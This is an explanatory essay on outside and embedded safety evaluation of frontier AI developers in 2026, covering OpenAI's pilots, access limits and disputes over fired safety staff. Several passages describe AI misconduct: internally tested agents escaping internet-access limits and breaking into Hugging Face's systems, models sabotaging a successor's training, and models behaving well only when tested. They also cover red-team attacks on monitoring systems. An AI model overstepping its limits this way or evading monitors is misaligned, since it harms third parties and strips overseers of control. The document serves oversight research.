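The dispute was short. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The reversal removed the American objection but did not give the institute a right of access to any model. In September, Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026) had described the institute's position as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government.

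### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even full access does little for users if the developer ignores the results. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper against relying on black-box audits, and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. Their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models.

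The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding.

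| Group of findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in government or other policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |

Only one of the 40 policy cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on without saying so. A developer might fix a flaw quietly because an announcement would help attackers, or because it found the flaw itself and sees no reason to credit anyone else. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion. A documented response can also overstate an evaluator's influence, since a safeguard may be too weak to solve the problem.

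The study measures responses of every kind, so it cannot show how often an outside finding delayed or stopped a release. The gpt-oss review changed how OpenAI tested the model, and the UK institute's jailbreak led to changes in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but OpenAI released both models.

The sample also leaves out flaws that testers reported under confidentiality agreements and never made public, whether or not the developer fixed them. Confidentiality can even hide evidence that a developer acted on a tester's advice. The reference that OpenAI had METR remove came from a passage about how the company had followed up on one of METR's recommendations.

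## Evaluators working inside AI laboratories

An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, records or staff. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic depended on records and interviews that no test of a model could have replaced. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. The pilots give outsiders material they could not have seen before, but on much narrower terms than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

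### What a test of the finished model misses

A company may use a model internally for months before customers see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise in that period. For example, a model with goals its developer did not intend might tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors every internal use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

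The main example is an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Two short trials of embedded work had taken place by then. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have done it, because customers have no access to those systems.

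METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and Charnock and colleagues cite the US laws that provide for this. These cases suggest that outsiders can work among valuable secrets without disaster. They are a poor guide to how much AI evaluators will see, because embedded evaluators get their access through a contract with the company, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to theirs.

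### The September pledges and the Forum's letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and described the arrangement as ongoing. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to very little.

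Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of organisations that hoped to do the evaluating. They asked for at least five things:

1. **Independence.** The developer does not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator has full editorial control, and no payment depends on the findings.
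2. **Differing viewpoints.** The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
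4. **Protection from retaliation.** The developer does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on avoiding them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The letter also mentions AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators operate. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all test AI models, had begun to use it. Reporting these conditions in a common format is useful even if the conditions are poor, because readers can then compare them.

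OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. Delaying publication for repairs is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but less so when the finding is that a company's monitoring policy is weak, since hardly anyone could exploit that.

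### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed an accord with the White House in September. It contained four commitments, including one to use external auditors, but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

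The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date would presumably face criticism rather than a fine. They set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, before any audit has taken place. Illinois's annual audits, by contrast, will have a deadline for publishing the report.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each is examining how models behave during training and internal use, or how well OpenAI would notice if the models misbehaved.

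| Evaluator | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Goodfire | A continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
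| METR | In phases, the first covering one training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | One report, after redactions and without results on internal-only models |

Apollo has the broadest questions, which cover a model from training to everyday use inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo is to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

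METR's first phase is narrower in scope but gives METR more freedom within that scope. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for results. It can sample versions of the model saved during training and read records of the model's behaviour. It sets its own priorities and can change its searches as it learns more. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

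Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will help OpenAI find and fix problems, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but helping a developer debug its product is different from telling the public whether that product is safe.

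### Transluce's terms against the Forum's conditions

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in enough detail to compare them with the letter. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests.

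The pilot's terms on independence are good. Transluce is a nonprofit, takes no payment for the pilot and has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. The weak point is that OpenAI must approve each team member. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company that wanted to exclude a persistent critic could probably use one of them to do so.

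OpenAI mostly determines whether the condition on differing viewpoints is met. It has brought in four organisations with different methods, which is a strength because METR may notice something that Transluce overlooks. But this first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it covers only some of the priority risks the signatories had in mind. Transluce's published terms don't mention a right to report disagreements with OpenAI's staff, though its editorial control presumably allows this.

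The transparency terms are mixed. Transluce can describe its methods and conditions, and it will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company, and Transluce can also take complaints to it if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. But OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so these grounds for redaction are much broader than the critical interests in the Forum's letter.

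Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, since such results could show rivals what it is about to release. But the rule removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators. Internal use was a main reason for putting evaluators inside companies, and outsiders have no other way to test the models OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors, the board committee would learn of it, but hospitals, regulators and customers would not.

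The published terms contain no explicit protection from retaliation. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, so it has no fee to withhold. But the two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce wants the broader and deeper access that would come with it. Because they have not settled the details, Transluce has a reason to be tactful.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like", so the pilot does not meet the Forum's fifth condition. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the letter two months earlier. They may have judged that six weeks of limited access was better than none and might lead to more. The risk is that other companies will treat the pilot's terms as normal.

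### The right to report a refusal

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

This may be the most useful clause in the agreement. In Dye's model of disclosure, silence protects a seller because buyers cannot tell whether there was anything to disclose. Readers of an ordinary evaluation similarly cannot tell what access the evaluators had. If a report finds no sign of deception, the evaluators may have seen all the relevant transcripts or none from the worst month. Readers who learn that the evaluators asked for that month's transcripts and OpenAI refused can give the clean result less weight, and they know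 roughly why. The prospect of publication also gives OpenAI a reason to grant such requests.

The clause is limited because evaluators cannot ask for records they don't know exist, a problem the academics had with Meta in 2020. OpenAI might also treat the name of a refused data set as non-public, which could make the report vague where readers most need detail. A count of refusals, like a count of redactions, would be a poor measure of openness, since a cautious evaluator might ask for little and get all of it.

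### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She read the announcements as saying that only two of the four organisations could really talk to OpenAI's staff.

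Apollo is one evaluator that can talk to a developer's employees, within limits. OpenAI has a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how the missing attestation limits its conclusions.

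The attestation rule has a fair purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. Evaluators can still follow up on a tip. If an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, they would know which logs to request. The list of approved contacts is harder to defend, because an engineer who believes that managers have ignored a problem is unlikely to raise it if the evaluators must first involve the company.

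Staff had a recent reason to be careful, because at the start of October OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

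The three replied in a joint letter on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reported being criticized for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denied sharing company secrets. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

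OpenAI stood by its decision. For CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it provided only its public statement, which referred to "a thorough investigation" and breaches of clear policies. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo stated that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

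Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which is normal for a personnel matter but makes its account impossible to check, and the three former employees have an obvious interest in defending their own. Either way, an employee who saw the company's point of contact for METR lose their job, without knowing exactly what the offence was, has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator.

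Clear rules could help here. A person on OpenAI's approved list knows that the conversation is allowed, so the list may protect some employees even though it silences others. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask them to protect employees who talk to evaluators in the same way.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx also objected that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that none could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. Internal messages would show what employees worried about before anyone wrote an official account. They would also expose personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI could reasonably refuse unrestricted access. It could still let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents.

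Korbak, by then outside the company, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was more welcoming because OpenAI had acted voluntarily and picked credible partners. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

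OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That fairly describes what METR can see of one training run, but it does not address the complaint that the evaluators see so little else.

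The worked example in the first section shows why breadth matters. In that example, 30% of systems had a serious flaw, and an evaluator with full access caught 80% of the flaws. Suppose each flaw arises in one of four equally likely parts of training and the evaluator has full access to only one part. The evaluator then catches 20% of all flaws. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 26.5%, only slightly below the 30% before the test. In the original example, the tester with restricted access caught 40% of flaws, which lowered the chance to 21.3%. Deep access to a small part of the problem can therefore be less useful than shallow access to all of it, unless the evaluators know where to look.

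Apollo raised a complaint of this kind within three weeks of the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The article says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, but OpenAI had offered only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage from the start, so the two sides may have understood "selected" differently. Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

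If Meinke's description is right, the limit affects some of Apollo's four claims more than others. Apollo could still examine whether that part of the training rewarded subversion. It could say very little about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in records of their daily work. The dispute also shows that the reporting right is working, since readers know about the limit months before Apollo's final report.

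### What Anthropic has put in place

METR has done the best-documented embedded work at Anthropic. But it began both its test of the monitoring systems and its study of research speed before Amodei made his pledge, so neither is evidence of what the pledge has changed.

In October, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Charnock and colleagues offer a way to judge this. They recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and see whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The company would publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt. Amodei's promise of an ongoing arrangement fits the recommendation for continuous work better than any of OpenAI's pilots does, provided evaluators remain at Anthropic after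 each assignment ends.

### From access to evidence

Even an evaluator with a senior employee's access may not be able to show that a model is safe. Soon after the September pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make evaluators' results useful. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators need something definite to check, and Cotra points out that AI companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

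OpenAI's September principles partly answer this objection. They define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its whole design on confirming or refuting such claims. It also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. The Belfer Center's search for documented responses to outside findings partly supports this concern.

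The claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use is definite but hard to confirm. A single transcript that clearly showed an attempt would refute it. If an evaluator read a random sample of n transcripts and found no attempts, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/n. For 3,000 transcripts, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, which would allow for as many as 1,000 attempts if the models had done a million tasks.

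The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises subversion in a transcript and that the sample is random. The sample may not be random if the developer picks the transcripts, and the evaluator then cannot be sure what is in the ones the developer held back, however many others it reads. For this purpose, METR's freedom to run its own searches within a training run is more useful than a much larger set of records that OpenAI has selected.
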